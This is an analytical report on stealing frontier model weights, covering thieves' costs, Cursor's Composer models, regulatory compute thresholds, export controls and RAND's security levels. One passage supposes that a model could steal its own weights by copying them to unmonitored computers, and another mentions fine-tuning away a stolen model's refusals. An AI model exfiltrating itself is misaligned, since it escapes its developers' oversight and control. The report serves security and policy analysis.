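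## What can a thief do with stolen weights, and what must they still pay for?

Developers keep several versions of a model's weights, and the value of a theft depends on which version the thief copies. Base weights come from pretraining alone. A base model continues text well but is unreliable at following instructions, using tools or working through a long problem, so the thief has to post-train it to get most of its potential capabilities. Finished weights also include the results of post-training, so a thief who copies them benefits from the developer's RL tasks, hired experts and failed experiments without paying for them.

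A thief with finished weights still needs a scaffold, chips to run the model on, and some upkeep. A free scaffold may be good enough, since METR found no clear advantage for the companies' own coding agents. Upkeep means keeping the servers running and either letting the model's knowledge go out of date or paying to update it. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, director of the RAND centre behind the 2024 report on weight security, says the thief also needs some knowledge of machine learning. The thief may also need to know the model's exact architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights don't always reveal. Nevo calls these two requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. A thief who also copies the developer's serving code gets the architecture with it.

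### Cursor as a lawful test case

Nobody has published an account of what a thief did with stolen frontier weights. The closest evidence comes from Cursor, which obtained its starting weights legally. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Çelebi (2026) reports in *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5* that Moonshot confirmed Cursor used the model through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

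Cursor had some advantages over a thief with base weights. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes fine-tuning and RL on text and images, so the released model had already been post-trained. Cursor also had a working RL system from earlier Composer models, and it learned what to train for from how people used its coding product.

Cursor began by comparing Kimi K2.5 with two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. According to Cursor, the tests measured how well each model predicted the company's code, what it knew about software libraries, and whether it could keep track of a file through many edits. Anyone can choose among open-weight models this way, but a thief seldom has such a choice.

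Most of the continued pretraining on code used sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase then extended them to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long jobs. A brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks followed.

During RL, the model never trained on the same problem twice. Cursor rewarded good coding style and clear communication as well as correct results, and penalised wasted effort, especially on easy problems. The model also learned to write the summaries of earlier work that compaction relies on.

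Cursor generated attempts on separate clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each training step, it sent them only the changes to the weights, compressed to a few gigabytes, through ordinary cloud storage. A thief could therefore spread much of the RL computation across several sites to make it harder to detect, though the cluster that updates a trillion weights would still be hard to hide.

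Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to cheaply produce the harder problems that the model's training required. An agent removes a feature from a working program, the model tries to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests grade the result. So a thief who wants to make a stolen model better at programming doesn't need to steal the original developer's RL tasks. The announcement also describes a method for correcting individual mistakes. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training software adds a reminder of the available tools at that point, measures how the reminder changes the model's output probabilities, and trains the model to match the new probabilities without the reminder.

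### How close Cursor got

Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored two to three points below both closed models. Cursor designed CursorBench and ran these comparisons, so outside results are more convincing.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports such results for Composer 2.5. On a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 63 in Cursor's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its developer's scaffold and set to reason more than it does by default. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task and Opus $4.14. These are customer prices, which may not reflect what the companies pay to run the models, but a nearly tenfold difference is large enough to suggest that Cursor's model is much cheaper to run.

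### How much of the compute was Cursor's own?

Critics accused Cursor of hiding the Chinese origin of Composer 2 after a user found Kimi's name in a model identifier. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, replied that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model "came from the base", according to Çelebi. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the additional training "a 4x scale-up". Kimi's share was a quarter if he meant that the total was four times Kimi's compute, or a fifth if he meant that Cursor added four times as much.

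The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor puts its own training at 85 percent of the total for Composer 2.5. The figure seems to come from a chart, which BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes as splitting the remaining 15 percent equally between Kimi K2, an earlier model, and the further training that turned K2 into K2.5.

That equal division is plausible. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running the next model in the series, says that it had about 15 trillion tokens of further pretraining on top of K2. If K2.5 had the same amount, the $6ND$ rule gives

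$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is half of Epoch AI's estimate of $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for K2.5 as a whole. It doesn't confirm the 85 percent figure. Cursor is the only source for that figure and had a reason to emphasise its own contribution.

None of these statements specifies whether "compute" means FLOP or chip-hours, which makes a large difference for RL. The table gives the cost both ways, at $2 per H100-hour. The higher figures assume the split is in FLOP and all of Cursor's training ran at 10 percent utilisation, within the range Denain and Wu use for RL. The lower figures assume the split is in chip-hours and Kimi's training took 6.5 million chip-hours.

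| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi's share of the total | 25% | 15% |
| Cursor's compute, as a multiple of Kimi's | 3 | 5.7 |
| Cost of Cursor's training, lower estimate | $39 million | $74 million |
| Cost of Cursor's training, higher estimate | $98 million | $185 million |

Synopticon Research estimates that Composer 2 cost $26 million to $35 million, a little below this range, because Synopticon assumes a lower cost for Kimi. Cursor used newer chips and did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which would reduce the actual cost. Experiments and salaries would increase it.

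By this measure, starting from Kimi K2.5 saved Cursor about $13 million of compute, and Cursor then spent several times as much on its own training. Someone who stole Composer 2.5 would get a model trained with 6.7 times as much compute as someone who downloaded K2.5. A few years ago, stealing base weights was nearly as good as stealing finished ones because almost all the compute was in the base model, but that is no longer true for a model like Composer 2.5.

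Cursor got more from Moonshot than the compute cost suggests. The $13 million excludes Moonshot's research, and Cursor's RL would have achieved very little without a capable model to start from. Some thieves could also spend less than Cursor did. The later training of Olmo's reasoning model took less than a tenth of the chip-hours used to train its base model, and a thief who wants only one narrow skill can stop training early.

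### Why Cursor moved on from Kimi

When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it was already working with SpaceXAI on "a significantly larger model from scratch, using 10x more total compute". If the 10x is relative to Composer 2.5 and the 15 percent share is measured in FLOP, the new run would use about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, close to Grok 4's total.

The new model was probably Grok 4.5, which the two companies released in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that they trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, but that it didn't beat the largest recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor's own data, along with science problems, research papers and other material that was mostly absent from Composer's training.

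Cursor hasn't explained the decision in detail, but it probably wanted to avoid the limits of a borrowed model, whose size, architecture and early training are already fixed. Those limits matter more to a company that wants to go beyond coding. Cursor also had access to far more chips than before, because SpaceX was buying it for $60 billion. Robinson had said in March that Cursor would do its own pretraining in future.

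A thief with stolen base weights could use post-training to bring the model close to the frontier in a field with plenty of checkable tasks, but frontier models would keep improving. To keep up, the thief would have to steal newer weights or start pretraining. Weights trained by another developer can still be useful for a long time, though. Cursor still offers Composer 2.5, which is built on such weights, and plans more models of that size.

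### What would it cost to run the model?

A thief with finished weights the size of Composer 2.5's could run them on one standard server. Kimi K2.5, in the compact format Moonshot released, needs about 630 gigabytes of chip memory, according to Shadeform's *Model Guide*. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves room for the model's working memory. The software is free, and *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the computing centre Discoverer, explains the whole process on a single server.

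Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* lists rental prices from $3.49 per chip-hour at Hyperbolic to about $6.31 at CoreWeave, with some Amazon prices slightly higher. Renting an eight-chip server therefore costs roughly $28 to $50 an hour. Buying one costs $320,000 to $420,000, according to IntuitionLabs.

How many people a server can support depends on its speed. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight, and the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at utilisation $u$ eight chips produce

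$$\frac{8 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times u}{2 \times 3.2 \times 10^{10}} \text{ tokens per second}$$

The server would produce about 1,240 tokens per second at 1 percent utilisation and about 6,200 at 5 percent, shared among everyone using it. A small group would probably be near the lower figure, because a server is most efficient when it handles many requests at once. Commercial services must do better than 1 percent, because at that utilisation server rental would cost at least $6 per million tokens, and Cursor charges $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2.5.

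The table covers four uses. The hundred users each have an agent that writes 40 tokens per second around the clock. The national service has ten million users who each give it one 100,000-token task a day, and enough chips to handle twice the average load. The last use is repeating Cursor's training for Composer 2.5 in 90 days.

| Use | Utilisation | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard task, on a server rented for a day | 1% | 8 H200s | $670 to $1,210 |
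| A hundred users | 1% | 32 H200s | $1.0 million to $1.8 million a year |
| A national service | 5% | About 30,000 H200s | $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion a year |
| Repeating Cursor's training | 10% to 25% | 17,000 to 43,000 H100s | $74 million to $185 million |

These estimates are rough, and the one for the national service depends heavily on how people use it. If each person used 5,000 tokens a day for ordinary questions, 1,500 chips would be enough. The estimates also treat every token as if the model had written it. Agents mostly reread earlier text, which is faster to process, so the estimates could be several times too high.

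One server can handle about 107 million tokens in a day, twice the largest budget in AISI's hacking tests. A single attempt couldn't use all of that capacity because the model writes tokens one at a time, so the thief would run many attempts in parallel. This approach suits problems where a program can identify the successful attempt.

A stolen frontier model may be bigger. Weights that fill two terabytes would need at least two of these servers, which would double the cost of the one-day task to between $1,340 and $2,420. A thief could also try to run a compressed copy. Novita AI's *Kimi K2.5 VRAM Requirements* describes a version of K2.5 reduced to about 240 gigabytes, which can run on a private computer that keeps most of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk. This version runs slowly, and storing each weight in fewer than two bits probably makes it less capable.

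A chip shortage affects the larger uses much more than the smaller ones. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes "almost no availability" of rented chips in early 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median on-demand price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 and H200 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The $1.60 figure is well below the H200 prices used here, partly because the group includes older and cheaper chips. A patient thief can eventually find eight chips, but renting 30,000 means signing a large contract with a provider that will want to know who its customer is.

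### Does inference scaling make weights less worth stealing?

Nevo argues that weights need protecting because they let a thief skip the largest costs. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, excluding staff and infrastructure. A thief would still have to pay to run the model, but that cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which Nevo calls "negligible".

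The interview appeared in August 2024, just before reasoning models made long and expensive answers normal. A year later, Ord argued that this change makes theft less attractive. He imagines that training compute levels off at about the scale of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times as much inference for each task. A thief gets the weights free but must still pay for all that inference. If inference is most of the cost of offering the model at scale, the theft saves relatively little.

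The disagreement depends on how many tasks the thief has. If producing the weights costs $T$, and the thief wants $n$ tasks at an inference cost of $c$ each, theft avoids this share of the total:

$$s = \frac{T}{T+nc}$$

Suppose a model's weights cost $500 million to produce and each task costs 50 cents in inference. A service that handles a billion tasks would spend $500 million on inference, so stealing the weights would save it half the total cost of producing and running the model. If each task needed 100 times as much inference, the service's inference bill would rise to $50 billion and theft would save only about 1 percent. For a group with 1,000 tasks, the same increase would raise the inference bill from $500 to $50,000, but theft would still save 99.99 percent of the total.

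Ord makes an exception for a group that wants very good performance on a few tasks, such as finding information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, because it can easily afford the extra inference. He adds that when more inference improves performance, more models become good enough for the purpose. That makes older and weaker models worth guarding too. But such a group may find that an open-weight model is good enough, and then it has no need to steal one.

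Nevo's word "negligible" still applies to small-scale misuse, since 50 million tokens cost $250 at half a cent per thousand, but not to the national service above, where a year of inference would cost more than most training runs. The two arguments are largely compatible because Ord's main case concerns someone who wants to compete with the developer for customers, while Nevo says in the interview that misuse is the greater worry.

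Ord's argument may apply less widely than it seems to, for two reasons. First, it assumes that developers put their extra compute into running models, but they have also put a great deal into RL, whose results stay in the weights. Second, when training makes a model cheaper to run, a thief gets more of its value free with the weights and has to pay less for inference. Composer 2.5, for example, came within four points of Opus 4.7 at about a tenth of the price per task.

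Stealing the weights also frees the thief from the developer's oversight. Nobody can log the thief's requests, cut off access, or prevent fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals. An attacker might well prefer stolen weights to a cheaper and better service where the developer monitors customers.

### Four kinds of thief

| Thief | What they usually have | What they still lack | Most likely reason to steal |
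|---|---|---|---|
| State with an AI programme | Chips, engineers, secure data centres | Possibly enough chips for wide use | Unreleased models for research, intelligence or military work |
| Rival company | Chips, engineers, customers | A safe way to use the model in public | A source of training data for its own models |
| Criminal group | Money for a few servers | Engineers and a discreet place to run the model | Attacks that open models can't yet manage, or extortion |
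| One person | Perhaps access as an employee | Almost everything else | Ideology, money or a particular attack |

A state can benefit most from stolen weights because it can run them in secret for as long as it likes. It probably wouldn't sell access to them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a country such as Russia could match OpenAI's prices without comparable chips and economies of scale. Publishing the weights would harm the state diplomatically, since the developer could probably recognise its own model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes the theft of models that companies use only internally as the real danger to American interests. A few hundred chips would be enough to run such a model for thousands of analysts or programmers.

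A rival company has the skills to use the weights but more to lose if it is caught. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects of using a stolen copy. A model's origin can also easily come out by accident, as it did with Cursor. A company could reduce the risk of being caught by using the stolen model only internally and training its own models on the stolen model's answers.

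Banerjee thinks that weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how its developer trained it. That is probably right about training methods, but it underrates how useful the weights are for distillation. A distiller who uses the developer's service often can't see the full chain of thought and may lose its accounts. With the weights, it can read every step of the reasoning, see the probability the model gave each possible token, and collect as many answers as its chips can produce, all without thousands of fraudulent accounts. However, companies that already get much of what they want through those accounts have less reason to risk a break-in.

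Criminal groups can afford to run a stolen model but may have trouble getting one. An attacker with the Code of Practice's budget of a million euros could rent an eight-chip server for a year, at $245,000 to $442,000, and still have more than half the money left. The benefit depends on how much better the stolen model is than an open one at the particular crime. The NCSC found that ordinary attackers were already doing well with cheap open models and don't need anything stronger. A group that wants to sell the weights has few possible buyers. Banerjee imagines other states paying over $100 million, but questions whether the weights would be worth much to them when open models are close behind. A group might make more by threatening to publish the weights than by selling them.

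One person acting alone is unlikely to break into a frontier developer, but might work there. Nevo gives an example of fifty employees with full access to the weights, each 98 percent certain not to steal them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody steals the weights is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 percent. For an employee who does steal them, the cost of running the model starts at under $1,000 for a day. A stranger who downloads a leaked copy pays the same, so a leak by one employee could supply every other thief in the table.

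Banerjee adds that the model itself might also steal its weights, by copying them to computers that nobody monitors. It would need the same eight chips as any other thief, and would have to pay for them or hack into computers that have them.

### How many months does a theft buy?

Open-weight models eventually match whatever a thief has stolen, and from then on anyone can have the same capability without stealing it. If open models reach a closed model's level $G$ months after its release, someone who steals it $r$ months before release and needs $d$ months to put it to use gets a lead of

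$$G + r - d$$

with $r$ negative if the theft comes after the release. Recent estimates of $G$ are mostly between four and seven months. Setting up a finished model takes perhaps two weeks, including some fine-tuning to remove its refusals. For a base model, Cursor gives an idea of the shortest realistic delay. It launched Composer 2 less than two months after Moonshot released K2.5, with an RL system that it had already built.

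| What the thief takes, and when | Months until it is useful | Lead over open models |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, three months before release | 0.5 | 6.5 to 9.5 months |
| Finished model, on the day of release | 0.5 | 3.5 to 6.5 months |
| Finished model, three months after release | 0.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 months |
| Base model, on the day the finished model is released | 2 | 2 to 5 months |

The last row assumes that the thief's post-training is as good as the developer's, which is optimistic for nearly any thief. A thief who first had to build an RL system and collect thousands of tasks could easily use up the whole lead doing so.

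The lead would be longer for skills where open models lag further behind, or if the Chinese companies that publish the best open models stopped publishing them. The Cipher Brief cites an older estimate that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind American AI. By that estimate, stealing a finished model three months before release would give a lead of 9.5 to 12.5 months.

All of this is much less than the "years of advantage" that Nevo thought theft might give in a contest between countries. Nevo was comparing the thief's position with what it would have been without the theft. That comparison may have been reasonable in 2024 for a country with no strong models of its own, but such a country can now download one.

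As Nevo argues, a stolen model is just as dangerous in the wrong hands after its developer has a better one. But the theft adds to the danger only until an open model can do the same harm. Even if that takes only three and a half months, an attacker may have plenty of time. At AISI's average of $10 per hacking run, an attacker could make thousands of attempts in the first week, before defenders could use the same model to find the flaws.

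A state could extend a short lead by using the stolen model to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee gives the hypothetical case of an unreleased model that makes research five times faster. A lead of 6.5 to 9.5 months would then allow as much research as 32 to 48 months at the old speed. No evidence supports a multiplier that large for a stolen model. Research at that speed would also take many chips to run copies of the model and the experiments they propose, so Ord's argument applies here too. A state short of chips would get much less out of the same weights.

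## Which stages do present rules control?

Most AI rules now in force apply to models based on how much computing power was used to train them, but regulators mainly enforce these rules when the models reach customers. Export controls restrict chips before training begins and, for a few weeks in June 2026, also restricted two finished models.

| Rule | What triggers it | What counts | What falls outside |
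|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Training a large general-purpose model | Training compute above $10^{25}$ FLOP, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Scaffolds and inference after release |
| EU guideline on modifications | Further training by another company | Compute above one third of the original model's | Smaller modifications, however dangerous |
| California's SB 53 | Starting or finishing a very large training run | Training compute above $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning | Smaller models, scaffolds and inference after release |
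| US chip export controls | Selling an advanced chip abroad | The chip's performance | What the buyer does with it |
| US rule on weights, January 2025 (withdrawn) | Exporting closed weights | Training compute above $10^{26}$ operations | Open-weight models |
| US action against Anthropic, June 2026 | Offering access to a finished model | Two particular models | Open weights already in circulation |

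### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. That much computing costs $12 million to $56 million by the formula used earlier. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Developers have to count the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and generating synthetic data for the model. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total, one based on the hardware used and the other on the model's architecture.

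Later training by the same developer counts too. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, everything the original provider builds on one large pretraining run belongs to the same model's lifecycle, even after release. A company therefore can't reset the count by renaming an improved checkpoint. On that reading, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series would be one model, since Kourabi and Patel trace them all to GPT-4o.

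Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models before release, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

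Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo concluding that the Act covers them with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the duties mean for day-to-day use.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

A company that trains someone else's model further becomes a provider itself if it uses more than one third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only "in exceptional circumstances". Even then, the company's duties cover only its own changes.

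According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses one third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for any other. The second figure is very low. At 10 percent utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, a company would reach it after spending about $190,000 on RL.

Suppose a firm starts from an open-weight model of Kimi K2.5's size, which took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and about $13 million of computing to train. The firm then spends $20 million on RL. It has spent more than the base model cost, but the guideline counts FLOP, not dollars. If both companies pay the same price for the same chips, the ratio that matters is

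$$\frac{C_m}{C_0} = \frac{S_m}{S_0} \times \frac{u_m}{u_0}$$

where $C$ is compute, $S$ is spending and $u$ is utilisation, with $m$ for the modification and 0 for the original model. Assume 25 percent utilisation for the original. If the firm's RL runs at 10 percent, the ratio is 0.62 and the firm becomes a provider. If it runs at 2 percent, near the level in Olmo's RL run, the ratio is 0.12 and the firm does not. At 2 percent, it could spend more than four times what the base model cost and still stay below the line.

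Some firms would cross the one-third line under almost any assumption. Cursor's reported training for Composer 2.5 was 5.7 times Kimi's share, which is well over the line if the figure is in FLOP. If it is in chip-hours, the training is still over the line unless utilisation was below about 1.5 percent.

Further training can also take a model over the main European threshold, which is for systemic risk. If the firm in the example used three times as many FLOP as the original developer, the total would be $2.3 \times 10^{25}$, more than twice the threshold, although the base model was below it.

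Smaller modifications can still change a model's capabilities substantially. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and OpenAI's reasoning training for o1 probably used less than a tenth. Another company could have made either improvement without becoming a provider. In the published experiments, restoring filtered biology knowledge took less than half a percent of pretraining compute.

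The allowance also grows with the base model. Someone modifying a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP could use up to $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP more, over five times the compute used for all of Kimi K2.5's training. The rule sensibly spares ordinary businesses that fine-tune models, but it does little to control dangerous post-training.

### California's higher threshold

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the National Law Review. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, have the most demanding duties.

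The law also counts post-training, adding any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer to the original training run. A company that starts with a model of Kimi K2.5's size would need about $9.4 \times 10^{25}$ more operations to reach the threshold, even if all of Moonshot's training counted towards the total.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and does not limit how large a model a company may train. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law also covers unreleased models by requiring large developers to report on catastrophic risks from using them internally. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law's aim as producing evidence for future policy and says the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

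CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that California's law and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers. Neither law therefore requires cloud companies to look for large training runs in the billing records they already have. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered computing providers.

### Frontier models below the threshold

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations. This is a serious problem for that threshold, because SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above it. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its largest models, but the law would not require a report for a frontier-level Claude model below the threshold.

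The table compares the two thresholds with Kaplan's statement and Epoch AI's estimates, of which those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Training compute | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below $10^{26}$ | Not disclosed | No |
| GPT-5 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | No |
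| Kimi K2.5 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ | No | No |

Lowering California's threshold to the European level would cover GPT-5, but it would also cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator could ask developers for basic information about that many models, but could hardly test them all thoroughly.

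Anthropic's figure also worries people who want international agreements based on monitoring computing power. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances while governments monitored every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the proposal assumed, more unmonitored clusters could train one.

A commenter replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. The commenter guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and that newer methods would reduce the figure to about $10^{26}$. Even then, a covert developer would need roughly 50,000 H100s for three months.

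### Would a limit on pretraining loss work better?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before RL. A developer would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it also reflects improvements in data and algorithms, but it leaves out everything the model gains from RL.

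Figures that Kaplan published in reply, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show the size of that gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The developers measured loss on different data and the capability tests used different settings, so the exact differences are uncertain.

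Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could encourage developers to do more RL, which carries alignment risks of its own. Anthropic proposes evaluating finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the next system's development is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal work. These measures would cover post-training directly, but they are harder to apply before a training run begins.

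### What a training threshold misses

Distillation can make a small training run look less significant than it is. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Regulators typically count the training compute of the student model but not the teacher's. This omission matters more when the teacher belongs to another company.

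Generating synthetic data raises a similar problem. It took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. The EU counts this compute, but President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, did not. Training the reward models that score attempts in RL also takes a great deal of compute, which Epoch AI says current rules miss entirely.

Existing thresholds also don't count the compute used to run a finished model. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in one design might require only $10^{24}$ in another that uses much more compute for inference. This is consistent with the rate Ord cites at which inference compute can replace training compute.

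Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use a threshold to find potentially risky models, then require notification and further scrutiny. Evaluations and risk assessments would help determine what safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler also recommend updating the threshold and using other measures alongside it.

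Compute has practical advantages for this purpose. Epoch AI notes that developers plan the approximate amount before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and regulators can compare it between companies. Capability scores are not available until a model exists, and a developer can influence them by choosing the scaffold or token budget.

The first-filter argument is convincing, but a first filter has to catch the models that most need scrutiny. The evidence from Anthropic suggests that a threshold of $10^{26}$ no longer catches them reliably. The European threshold does better for now, but it also covers more models.

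California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, which gives the state a way to correct its threshold. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour a compute threshold. One way to keep the advantages of compute would be to use it to identify the companies that need oversight, then evaluate all their strongest models, including those below the threshold.

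### Export controls on chips and weights

American chip controls apply earlier than any of these thresholds. The October 2023 revision measured chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800 at its peak speed for 16-bit operations. The government has since changed which chips it will license for sale to China.

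A chip shortage can limit pretraining, RL and large-scale inference, so chip controls can work regardless of which stage adds the most capability. But they do not distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and a company may be able to rent chips in another country instead of importing them. They also do not prevent a group that already has eight suitable chips from running a stolen model.

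The United States also briefly had a rule for weights, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. It restricted exports of closed weights and, as Kumar and Manning explain, used a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP to identify "controlled models". It exempted open weights, which anyone abroad could already download. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect.

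The rule would have controlled lawful transfers, such as a developer moving weights to a foreign data centre. It could not have stopped a thief from copying weights. If it had stayed in force with the same threshold, it would also not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### June and July 2026

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

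On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

This controlled access to models that Anthropic had already trained. The company could withdraw them from customers without deleting the weights. The government could act without knowing how much of the models' capability came from pretraining, RL or anything else, which makes access controls more flexible than a compute threshold.

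They also depend on the developer still controlling the model, so they would not have worked on open weights. A model withdrawn from the market can still be stolen.

The government has published little about how it makes these decisions. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the administration was still withholding information about its AI testing framework in early November. A developer cannot prepare for criteria it has not seen, whereas it can estimate before training whether it will cross a compute threshold.

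### What would new laws add?

California is considering controls at more stages. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under these proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the development or use of AI that designs its own successors. The proposals date from November and are not current duties under SB 53.

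As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Status and main difference | Stage it mainly affects |
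|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Revised bill; sets no binding federal safety standards | Finished models |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Bill; requires approval before an advanced model's release | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer; puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Development and release |

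The SAFE AI Act would give regulators the best view of post-training, because evaluators inside a company could observe changes that don't require a new pretraining run. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months.

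## Where should weight security and access controls be strongest?

Developers still have a lot of choice in how closely they guard their models. Guarding everything equally well would be slow and expensive, so they have to decide which assets to protect most strictly and against which attackers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

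| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates | Little beyond ordinary good practice |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews | Best industry practice applied everywhere |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by several people; two independent layers of defence | About a year for most of the urgent measures |
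| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers | Much larger losses of productivity and convenience |
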